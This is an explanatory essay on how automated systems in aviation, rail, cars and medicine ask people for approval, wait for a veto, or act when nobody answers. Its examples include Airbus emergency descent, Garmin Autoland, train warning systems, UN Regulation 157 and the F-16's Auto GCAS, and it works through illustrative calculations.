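Bad displays could explain most of these results. Olson has some sympathy with this view and quotes the design researcher Donald Norman, who blamed "inappropriate feedback and interaction" rather than too much automation. Hahn and Hansman's comparison of voice, text and map displays tests this explanation.

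| How the clearance arrived | All errors caught at any stage | Storm errors caught immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 76% | 56% |
| Text | 78% | 52% |
| Route drawn on the map | 91% | 100% |

Pilots who saw the new route and the storm on the same screen caught every storm error before reading the clearance back or programming the computer. With voice or text, pilots caught nearly all of them eventually, but only about half straight away. The shared screen's advantage in the first column is not statistically significant, but its advantage in the second is. Catching errors that early could matter when a person has only a few seconds to veto an action.

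The map's benefit was less clear for routing errors. It did significantly better than voice, but there were too few errors to show that it did better than text. A map of where the aircraft will go doesn't show why the controller wants it there.

A simple equation shows what a better display can and cannot do:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{look}) \times P(\text{understand} \mid \text{look})$$

People can look at the right information and still miss an error. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. If only 40% of pilots opened that page and about 75% of them understood it, 30% of all pilots would catch the error. A perfect layout would raise that to 40%, while getting twice as many pilots to open the cluttered page would raise it to 60%. When the automation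 does more than expected, the main problem is that people don't look, so a clearer layout isn't enough.

A system can draw a person's attention to information with a change of colour or a sound. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends signals that stand out from the background and from each other, and data shown alongside past and expected values. Its example is a marathon runner in hospital whose resting heart rate is so low that it keeps setting off the alarm. Staff who can see the runner's normal rate can tell that the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient. This is design guidance based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, so it doesn't show how many more errors people would catch.

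Jalaeian and colleagues also suggest that displays that pop up only under certain conditions suit simple, predictable situations, while complex and uncertain ones generally need information that is always visible. This is a problem for notify-then-act designs in complex situations, because a countdown message is a pop-up. Someone who has been watching a map for ten minutes can judge a proposed turn quickly, but someone who sees only the message has to work out the situation first.

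Better displays would fix some of the problem. For instance, flight computer software could compare the plan before and after a change and highlight the deleted limits. But if it highlighted every difference, the deletion could get lost among dozens of harmless ones. To highlight only the important differences, its designers would have to predict which those were, and they had already guessed wrong about parallel runways.

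### Consent compared with exception

If people often approve actions they should refuse, asking for approval may be no better than acting unless they object. Experiments on people supervising several drones have compared the two approaches, with inconsistent results.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell summarise two experiments led by Heath Ruff. In the first, which Ruff published with S. Narayanan and Mark Draper in 2002, participants supervised up to four simulated aircraft. Management by consent produced better performance and better awareness of the situation than either manual control or management by exception. A follow-up in 2004 found no difference.

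Cummings and Mitchell tested four versions of a decision aid with 12 participants, who each directed four simulated drones on bombing missions. Three people used each version. The first version was a table of times and targets, and the second put the same information on a coloured timeline. The third also predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto the action. Each person completed a quiet 30-minute session with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13.

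Occasionally, a chat message cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure the drone did not attack it. This tests whether people use a veto when they have a definite reason to. Participants wrongly destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions, a significant difference. People using the table or the automatic version made more of these errors than people using the other two versions, but the differences between the four versions were not significant.

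Cummings and Mitchell see evidence of automation bias in the automatic version, meaning that operators did not look for signs that the computer was wrong. Automation bias may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the people using the table fired the weapons themselves and also did badly. Operators may also have missed the chat message, in which case they would attack the wrong target with or without a veto box. Eight errors among 12 people are too few to separate these explanations.

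The third version produced the worst overall scores in the busy sessions. Cummings and Mitchell treat it as the closest to management by consent, but the comparison is loose because it suggested changes to the schedule, not the firing of weapons. This version highlighted likely busy periods 5 minutes ahead and 15 minutes ahead in the same way, although only the 5-minute predictions were fairly reliable. Under pressure, the operators treated all the predictions as equally likely and kept asking to postpone attacks, which added to their work. A notice about a future action may therefore also need to show how likely the prediction behind it is to be right.

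Air traffic controllers could face a similar problem under proposals to let aircraft choose more of their own paths. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied controllers, pilots and dispatchers working with the rules of such a system, in which the controller would step in only for exceptions. A controller who steps in early may interrupt a pilot who already has the situation under control, but waiting for clear evidence leaves less time to act.

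### When warnings become routine

Most experiments on approval last a few hours, but people may work with the same automation for years. Over that time, they can come to rely on its warnings and take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. They can also get so used to its notices that they stop looking when one appears.

Inagaki's student drivers started with three trials without an alert, in which they had to watch the car ahead and decide for themselves when to brake. Once they had a reliable alert, they began to use it to decide whether emergency braking was necessary. They largely stopped making that judgement themselves, and they braked late when the alert failed to sound.

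Seven correct alerts is not many. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2), which gives a 1 in 9 chance that the next alert will fail. The students presumably assumed that the equipment worked, as most drivers would.

Habituation follows from similar reasoning. Suppose that 1 in 200 proposed actions is wrong, and that a careful check takes 10 seconds and catches 55% of errors, the rate for routing errors in Hahn and Hansman's experiment. Checking every action then takes about an hour per error caught. If 1 in 20 actions is wrong, it takes about six minutes. So the more reliable the machine is, the less each check seems to achieve, and in the first case skipping a check makes no difference at least 199 times out of 200. Train drivers who cancel warnings by routine and people who approve an AI agent's requests without reading them have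 probably learned this from experience.

An hour of checking is worthwhile if the error would crash an aircraft, but not if it would put a file in the wrong folder. A designer can have the system ask for approval only before actions that would do serious harm if they were wrong, and let the rest go ahead with a way to reverse them. The pilots in the survey were likewise more willing to give up consent for less critical tasks. But the designer has to know in advance which actions are critical, and deleting a few altitude limits may not have seemed critical.

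## Countdowns that act when nobody answers

When a countdown runs out without a response, the person may have been content with the action or may have been unconscious. Some designers therefore use the countdown both to let the person refuse the action and to test whether they can respond. The action that follows silence should then depend on what would be safest if the person could not respond.

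### Descending when the crew is silent

In August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios climbed out of Larnaca without enough cabin pressure. The crew did not recognise the problem and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out, and the aircraft crashed near Athens with 121 people on board. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) uses this accident to introduce automatic emergency descent, which became standard on the A350-1000 (Airbus, 2018).

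Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin. It is normally 6,000 to 8,000 feet. When it passes 14,000 feet, the system alerts the crew and starts a 15-second countdown. If the crew does nothing, the autopilot engages, moves the aircraft 3 nautical miles to one side of its route to avoid other traffic, and descends. The system also sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the emergency code, to alert controllers. The aircraft descends at 5 knots below its maximum operating speed, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation, and stops at 10,000 feet or at the lowest safe altitude over high ground.

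In the concept that FlightGlobal reported in 2009, the crew could prevent the automatic descent by cancelling the warning or taking positive control of the aircraft before the countdown ended. They can also disarm the function with a guarded button. According to training slides in Airbus' *Technical solutions and design enhancements* (2017), the crew can interact with the system at any time, so they can interrupt the descent as well as veto it. If the collision-avoidance system issues an advisory during the descent, the autopilot follows the advisory first, then resumes the descent if the cabin still needs it.

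Airbus puts the time of useful consciousness after a loss of pressure in cruise at 15 seconds or less, depending on the altitude, so a pilot without an oxygen mask may be unable to respond by the time the countdown ends. This design starts the descent even if the pilot has passed out, when waiting for approval would be fatal.

A slow leak is harder to handle because a pilot short of oxygen may be awake but confused when the countdown begins. A confused pilot can still cancel the descent, because the countdown only tests whether someone responds.

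Silence is also fairly weak evidence that the crew is unconscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of crews whose cabin passes 14,000 feet are incapacitated, and that 10% of the able crews are too busy to respond within 15 seconds. The chance that a silent crew is incapacitated is then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.34$$

So about two in three crews that don't answer would be fine. The system should still descend, because an able crew should be descending too. Wrongly assuming that the pilots are incapacitated does little harm when the automatic action is also the correct procedure.

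Crews who are awake don't always follow that procedure promptly. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, describes a crew who received a warning of excessive cabin altitude about two hours into a flight. The procedure was to put on oxygen masks and descend. But the pressurisation data looked normal, so the crew doubted the warning, looked for guidance in a manual, and put on their masks about 7 minutes later. That warning came at a cabin altitude of 9,550 feet, too low to start the A350's countdown. Still, a crew that doubts a countdown has to decide to stay high, rather than staying high by default while it investigates, as it would with an ordinary warning.

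### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and can shut down the engines. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified it in May 2020. It is mainly for private and business aircraft, many of which have only one pilot.

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a red button, and it can also start by itself. The next table combines the timings that King Air Magazine (2023) gives for the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, with general descriptions from the American and British regulators.

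| What starts the sequence | What happens before Autoland takes over |
|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | A delay of up to 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft |
| The pilot touches no Garmin control for 20 minutes | An advisory message, then an amber message and a chime after 1 minute, then a red message and another chime 30 seconds later, when Autoland starts |
| Cabin pressure fails above 20,000 feet | The autopilot turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, then Autoland starts if the crew does nothing for 1 minute |
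| The aircraft flies erratically | The system steadies the aircraft, then checks whether the pilot responds |

The timings vary by aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, gives a delay of 2 minutes before automatic activation.

In the pressure-loss sequence, the aircraft descends first and with very little warning, because the people on board need oxygen and the descent is harmless. The system allows a minute or more before it commits them to a landing. In the inactivity sequence, the system prompts twice before it acts, because a healthy pilot on a long, quiet flight may well touch nothing for 20 minutes.

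Once Autoland takes over, it transmits a mayday call, sets the emergency transponder code and looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. Unless terrain or an obstacle is close, it then flies straight and level for 25 seconds. Controllers cannot veto Autoland's actions, but the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains this pause as time for them to move conflicting traffic.

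A pilot can cancel Autoland at any point with one press of the autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot key. This is quick, but a frightened passenger could also do it. As a partial remedy, the display confirms the cancellation and shows passengers how to restart the system, according to Garmin's announcement in 50SkyShades' *FAA certification for Garmin Autoland on general aviation aircraft achieved*.

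Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, respond to collision-avoidance advisories or follow controllers' instructions. It will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway, and some software versions may choose a closed runway. These risks are easy to accept when nobody is flying the aircraft but harder to justify when a healthy pilot is on board, which is a good reason for Garmin to wait longer than Airbus does.

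### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. According to their operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the emergency descent and Autoland then engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely. Garmin confirmed in a statement quoted by King Air Magazine that this was the first time Autoland had handled a real emergency from beginning to end.

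Neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reproduces a statement from the operator's chief executive, who explains that the pilots decided to leave the system on. They were in cloud and icing conditions among mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system, tried to communicate, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

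Meanwhile, Autoland was broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" to everyone on the frequency. Another pilot in the area heard one of the crew report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask, and then heard nothing more from him. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. The FAA's first statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), also describes the pilot as having lost communication.

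After the countdown, Autoland wrongly reported that the pilots were incapacitated, but it landed the aircraft well. The pilots had plenty of time to interrupt, since one broadcast gave 19 minutes to touchdown, but they had no way to indicate that they were well and wanted Autoland to continue. The operator complained of the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", in which a crew either accepts everything or switches it off and flies by hand. A button that kept Autoland flying but removed the claim of incapacitation would have given controllers better information, but it would also have been one more control to understand in an emergency.

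The account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer, which had an interest in presenting the choice as deliberate. But the choice seems reasonable, because the pilots gave up some control over the route and gained time to watch for further problems, while keeping a simple way to take over.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and the December landing was still the only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is very little evidence about reliability, although Garmin's test flights add more. Garmin's wording also does not rule out activations that a pilot cancelled early. Counting those would show how often the system activates when a pilot is quiet but conscious.

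### A shock that the patient can hold off

The wearable defibrillator, a vest that monitors the heart's rhythm, applies the same test to a patient. If it detects a dangerous rhythm, it can deliver an electric shock. It vibrates and sounds an alarm first, and a patient who is awake can delay the shock by pressing and holding two buttons. If the patient faints and lets go, the vest delivers the shock.

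Holding a button is a better test of whether someone is conscious than pressing it once, because a patient who passes out while holding the buttons regains the protection at once. A pilot who cancels a descent and then passes out is unprotected at least until the system starts another countdown.

Jeffrey Olgin and colleagues tested the vest in a randomised trial, *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (2018). They enrolled 2,302 people who had recently had a heart attack and whose hearts were pumping weakly, and assigned 1,524 of them to wear the vest. Over about 90 days, 20 people in that group (1.3%) received an appropriate shock and 9 (0.6%) received an inappropriate one. Those nine also had the buttons, but presumably they missed the alarm, or did not press or hold the buttons in time. A veto therefore does not always work, even when the action is as unpleasant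 as an electric shock.

The trial's main measure was sudden deaths and deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain. The death rate from any cause was also lower with the vest, at 3.1% against 4.9%, but this was a secondary result and the vest could not plausibly prevent every kind of death.

A bigger problem was that many patients did not wear the vest. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 had it on at the time. Patients can take the vest off if it is uncomfortable or they are tired of its alarms, and the countdown cannot protect them while it is off.

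### When the answer removes the protection

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) for trains has the opposite weakness. As a train approaches a signal, equipment on the track triggers a sound in the cab. A bell or chime means the signal is clear, and a horn means it shows some kind of restriction. The driver has to press a button to acknowledge the horn, and if they don't press it in time, the brakes apply automatically. If they do, the brakes stay off and a yellow and black disc, known as the sunflower, remains in view as a reminder.

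Silence is safe here because the train stops if the driver has collapsed. The problem is that the system stops monitoring once the driver has responded, according to the glossary of an inquiry by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) into a 1991 accident in the Severn Tunnel. One press shows only that the driver is awake enough to press a button, but braking then depends entirely on the driver.

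It makes sense to let drivers cancel the warning, because a yellow signal tells them to prepare to stop at a later one, and a train that braked to a halt at every yellow would be of little use. But British engineers originally built AWS for mechanical semaphore signals. Colour-light signals have several restrictive settings, and the same horn covers double yellow, single yellow and red. A driver on a busy line may hear it and press the button many times a day, nearly always without danger.

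In August 2007, a train passed a red signal at Didcot, in southern England. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2008) traced the error to the driver's approach to the previous signal, which was yellow. The driver probably expected it to change to a less restrictive setting, misjudged the situation, and lost focus without registering what the signal showed. He also cancelled two Automatic Warning System (AWS) warnings in quick succession without checking the signal, and each cancellation prevented the automatic braking that would otherwise have followed. The investigators attributed the error to a combination of these factors, not to the cancellations alone.

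A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a habitual press reveals. Suppose that a driver fails to take in 1 restrictive signal in 1,000, and presses the button 95% of the time even then, compared with 99.9% of the time when paying attention. After a press, the chance that the driver has missed the signal is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.999} \approx 0.00095$$

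or about 1 in 1,050. The press has hardly changed the odds, but the machine treats it as sufficient reason to withdraw the brakes.

Queensland Rail in Australia used a system with the same flaw. ATSB's *Automatic warning system alert limitations* criticises it for giving the same alarm and visual indication for every restrictive signal, with no higher-priority alert for a red one, and warns that drivers could become habituated, leaving safety dependent on rules and procedures. An earlier investigation had reached the same finding, which ATSB's *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)* records as only partially addressed, and the later record ends by listing the issue as "Not addressed".

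British railways have added the Train Protection and Warning System. It applies the brakes if a train passes an equipped signal at red or approaches it too fast, as the Rail Accident Investigation Branch explains in its report on a steam train that passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett in 2015. The driver cannot prevent this braking by acknowledging an AWS horn.

Earlier in that journey, the driver had failed to acknowledge an AWS warning within the 2.7 seconds allowed, and the brakes came on. The train should have stopped and the driver should have contacted the signaller. Instead, according to Rail Technology Magazine, the driver and fireman took an action that cancelled the braking after the train had slowed by only about 8 mph. They considered the braking unnecessary, but the same action also disabled any later braking by either system, including at the red signal further on.

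An acknowledgement is safer if it cancels only the current action and the machine keeps checking. The defibrillator does this by making the patient hold the buttons. A train can do it by continuing to check its speed after the driver responds.

### What a car should do with a silent driver

A self-driving system that reaches the limit of its abilities sends a takeover request. The simplest systems give the driver a set time to resume driving and then switch off, which leaves nobody driving if the driver is asleep. A car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in the ten seconds after such a request.

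Professionals can also mishandle abrupt handovers. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying sometimes over-corrected, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

Inagaki and Sheridan compared several kinds of takeover request by their expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The benefit is *a* when the driver resumes successfully and *b* when the machine carries on and brings the car to a safe state. The loss when nobody is driving is *c*. The driver resumes with probability *r*, refuses with probability *v* and stays silent with probability *s*, where *r* + *v* + *s* = 1.

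Under simple disengagement, a driver who does not feel able to take over has no way to refuse. Refusal and silence both leave the car without a driver:

$$U_{\text{simple}} = ar - c(v+s)$$

If the request includes a veto, the machine keeps driving for those who refuse, but still switches off when the driver is silent:

$$U_{\text{veto}} = ar + bv - cs$$

In the third design, the machine keeps control until the driver acts:

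$$U_{\text{keep}} = ar + b(v+s)$$

The table gives the results for *a* = 1, *b* = 0.8, *c* = 10, *r* = 0.90, *v* = 0.06 and *s* = 0.04. These values are illustrative, not measured.

| Design | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Simple disengagement | 0.90 − 10 × 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Disengagement with a veto | 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.06 − 10 × 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Machine keeps control until the driver acts | 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 | 0.98 |

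Subtracting one formula from another gives the gain from each feature. The veto adds (*b* + *c*)*v*, or about 0.65, because it rescues the drivers who would otherwise have had to stay silent. Keeping control adds another (*b* + *c*)*s*, or about 0.43, because it also rescues those who cannot respond. With these values of *a* and *c*, simple disengagement does more good than harm only if at least 10 in 11 drivers resume in time.

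Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a request that announces an immediate switch-off. It ranks last because fewer drivers manage to resume control, and those who do are likely to drive worse.

The ranking of the other three holds whatever the exact numbers, as long as some drivers refuse, some are silent, and the machine's fallback is better than having nobody drive. The weakest assumption is that drivers resume equally often under all three designs, because more of them may ignore the request if they know the car will act without them. But even if the share who resume fell from 90% to 50% in the third design, its expected utility would be 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90, still well above the veto's.

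That result depends on a good fallback. A car that has lost its sensors might stop in a fast lane, and *b* could then be far below 0.8 or even negative. This matters because a fault in the machine may be why it needs the driver.

The same model helps to decide whether the car should slow down while it waits. Slowing gives the driver more time and might raise the share who resume from 90% to 95%. Under simple disengagement, that increase adds (*a* + *c*) × 0.05 = 0.55. If the machine can keep control, it adds only (*a* − *b*) × 0.05 = 0.01. A higher share would even do harm if drivers were worse than the machine in an emergency, since more of them would take over. But slowing also makes any crash less severe under every design.

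### The takeover rules in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets international rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways without requiring the driver to watch the road. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. Its sequence resembles Inagaki and Sheridan's third design.

| Stage | What the car must do |
|---|---|
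| Takeover request begins | Keep driving. It may slow down but should not normally stop |
| Within 4 seconds | Make the request more insistent, including a signal that the driver can feel |
| After at least 10 seconds without a takeover | Begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, with the hazard lights on |
| During the manoeuvre | Slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², unless the driver takes over |
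| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay still until the driver acts |

After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. Otherwise, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request. If it can plan for an event, such as the end of the permitted road, it must make the request early enough to stop beforehand. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it must make the request at least 524 metres before the limit.

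The regulation also sets a stricter test for the driver's response than the AWS button does. When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to the request, the system switches off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. A drowsy driver who grabs the wheel by reflex is therefore less likely to lose the system's help.

Even when no countdown is running, the car has to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate movements or use of the controls. If it cannot find enough of them within 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning has no effect for another 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request. It can therefore detect a sleeping driver while the road is empty, before it reaches a situation it cannot handle.

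People disagree about whether a car that stops itself still counts as SAE Level 3. Under the 2016 definition of that level, the driver provides the fallback. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed changing the definition so that the machine takes over this role when the driver does not respond.

### Lane changes that the car announces

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Its first version took effect in 2024 and required the driver to order a lane change or confirm one that the car proposed. Amendments in 2025 allowed the car to start lane changes itself on motorway-type roads. The car must announce each change in advance, and the driver can prevent or override it.

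An announced lane change goes ahead unless the driver objects, whereas after a takeover request the car keeps doing what it was doing until the driver acts. The lane change design relies on the driver to notice what the car's sensors have missed, so if the driver is asleep, the car changes lanes without that check.

The announcement therefore only offers the driver a veto. A separate monitoring system, which Regulation 171 also requires, has to establish whether the driver is paying attention. That is safer than inferring attention from silence, but it doesn't show what the driver knows. For example, a camera can confirm that a driver is facing the road, but not that they have seen a motorcycle in the next lane.

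## Automatic action held back until the last moment

Some systems warn early, leave the task to the person, and act only when the person is about to run out of time. They do not ask for permission or treat silence as an answer. Because they do not intervene while the person is coping, they seldom annoy the person or interfere with their control.

A machine that waits until the last moment to act leaves people almost no time to veto the action, so anyone who disagrees usually has to override it after it has begun.

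### Pulling up a fighter jet

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or pass out in a hard turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers had tried six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off.

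Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that only a system that could take control as well as warn could substantially reduce accidents any further. The F-16 received such a system, Auto GCAS, in 2014.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, and scans the ground ahead to build a profile of its highest points. It keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. When that path is about to touch the profile, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

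Two chevrons on the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot, move towards each other as the danger grows, and a warning sounds before the system takes over.

The F-22 uses the same recovery manoeuvres but triggers them at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. This is simpler, but an altitude that is safe in a shallow descent can be too low in a fast, steep dive.

The designers of Auto GCAS required, in order of priority, that the system do no harm, not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and it cannot save anyone who has done so.

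### How late the system can wait

The developers had pilots fly towards the ground at various dive and bank angles and pull up at their own comfort limit, to find out when an automatic pull-up would be a nuisance. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call the resulting margin the "nuisance budget". It is the time between the moment when a pull-up would no longer annoy the pilot and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would just clear the ground.

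Burns put the pilots' own limit at about 1.5 seconds. Her team set Auto GCAS to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided but enough for a computer.

She described the 1.5 seconds as time to impact, but it makes more sense as time before the last possible pull-up. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees at 820 feet a second, or about 560 mph. A 5-g pull leaves roughly 4 g to bend its path upwards, so the height it loses while levelling out is about

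$$\frac{v^2}{4g}(1-\cos 45^\circ) = \frac{820^2}{4 \times 32.2} \times 0.293 \approx 1{,}530 \text{ feet}$$

The jet is descending at 580 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds before impact it is only 870 feet up, too low for a 5-g pull to save it. A pilot who starts to recover 1.5 seconds before the last possible pull-up would do so at about 2,400 feet. Auto GCAS would take over between about 2,000 and 1,700 feet. The calculation leaves out the time needed to roll level and build up the pull, so the real heights would be greater.

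In this example, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up 0.7 to 1.25 seconds before the jet reaches the point where the system takes over. If the pilot is still diving this late, something is probably wrong, so waiting until then is a simple way for the system to avoid most conflicts with the pilot.

### Where the pilot's control lies

Inagaki describes Auto GCAS as giving a "pull-up" warning and taking control only if the pilot does not respond. This looks like level 6 on the scale of automation, except that the pilot is expected to respond by pulling up aggressively, which is what the computer was about to do.

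A pilot who vetoed the recovery would continue the dive in the belief that the computer was wrong, for example because of an error in its map. The chevrons give an attentive pilot some notice, but there is very little time to make this judgement. In the first illustrative distribution of response times used earlier, only about 1% of people respond within 0.8 seconds. A fighter pilot with a hand on the stick is surely faster, but would still have to decide that the computer was wrong while diving at the ground. A pilot who blocked the recovery and then reconsidered would probably be too late to avoid a crash.

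In practice, the pilot can therefore either switch the system off beforehand or override the manoeuvre once it starts. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, confirms on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system has a pilot override.

The pilot can also add to the manoeuvre. The first pilot Auto GCAS saved, in November 2014, was in a steep strafing attack. He helped by pulling back on the stick, reached 7 g, and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. Allowing the pilot to add to the manoeuvre avoids the problem in the Nagoya crash, where the autopilot worked against the pilot.

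### Saves

Automatic recovery is most clearly justified when the pilot cannot respond. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over 3 miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. The instructor judged that the student had less than four seconds to live. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had done this until they watched the cockpit video.

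AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli arm repeated the higher figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's figures may be lower because its page is older.

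Shapiro reports an early Air Force projection that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet, and even the lower count exceeds that. Each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt in a case like the student's. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, claimed that the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 versions that first received it. He works for the laboratory that developed it, so a comparison of crash rates before and after it was introduced would be better evidence.

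Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. The US Navy now plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Whether pilots trust it

Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to the system despite its potential to save lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators.

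Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because it was reliable in tests and because the chevrons let them anticipate when it would act. They liked that it recovers with a wings-level pull-up, as pilots are taught to do. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers' side and credit the system's success partly to how closely the engineers' culture matched that of the test pilots.

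Test pilots who know a system well are likely to trust it more than other pilots do. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that they too generally accepted Auto-GCAS and trusted it appropriately. Their trust came partly from the lives it had already saved.

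Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect Auto GCAS to save them every time might fly more aggressively. The designers estimated that it could have prevented up to 98% of past ground collisions, so at least 1 in 50 would still have happened. The chevrons could increase the risk because they show pilots how much room is left, which pilots could use to fly lower. Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons had the potential to change how pilots fly. If pilots start pulling up later on purpose, a late pull-up is no longer a reliable sign of trouble for the system to act on.

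The same approach may be harder to use in light aircraft, which spend much of their time near airports, where flying towards the ground is normal and a system has to recognise a landing. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations from an experimental version over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, which is a small sample for judging rare failures.

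### Three schemes for a distracted driver

Car makers face the same choice between warning, waiting and acting, but their customers have much less training. Inagaki and Furukawa (2004), in *Computer Simulation for the Design of Authority in the Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared three schemes for a car whose cruise control cannot brake hard enough. The earlier comparison of levels 4, 6 and 6.5 comes from this simulation.

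Two cars travel at 100 km/h, one behind the other. After a long series of gentle slowdowns that the cruise control handles well, the car in front brakes at 0.4 g. The cruise control responds with its ordinary brake, which gives only 0.2 g, and a second later recognises that this is not enough. It then does one of three things:

- It sounds an alert and leaves the emergency braking to the driver.
- It sounds an alert and brakes at 0.4 g if the driver has not responded within 2 seconds.
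- It sounds an alert and brakes at 0.4 g immediately.

In this version of the second scheme, a driver who disagrees with the automatic emergency braking can stop it. But all the simulated emergencies are genuine, and no simulated driver stops the braking.

The drivers start vigilant and respond to an alert in about 1.5 seconds. In the main version, ten uneventful slowdowns in a row make them less attentive. Their average response time rises to 2 seconds, then 3, and eventually they stop responding and never recover. Before that point, a driver becomes more alert again if the car in front comes alarmingly close but the cruise control handles it. A few drivers panic at the alert and do nothing useful.

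The table shows how many of 5,000 simulated trips ended in a collision, when each trip had 100 slowdowns before the emergency.

| Share of startling slowdowns | Gap between cars | Alert only | Alert, then brake after 2 s | Alert and brake together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 m | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 50 m | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 m | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 m | 1,478 | 1,280 | 0 |
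| 20% | 80 m | 28 | 0 | 0 |
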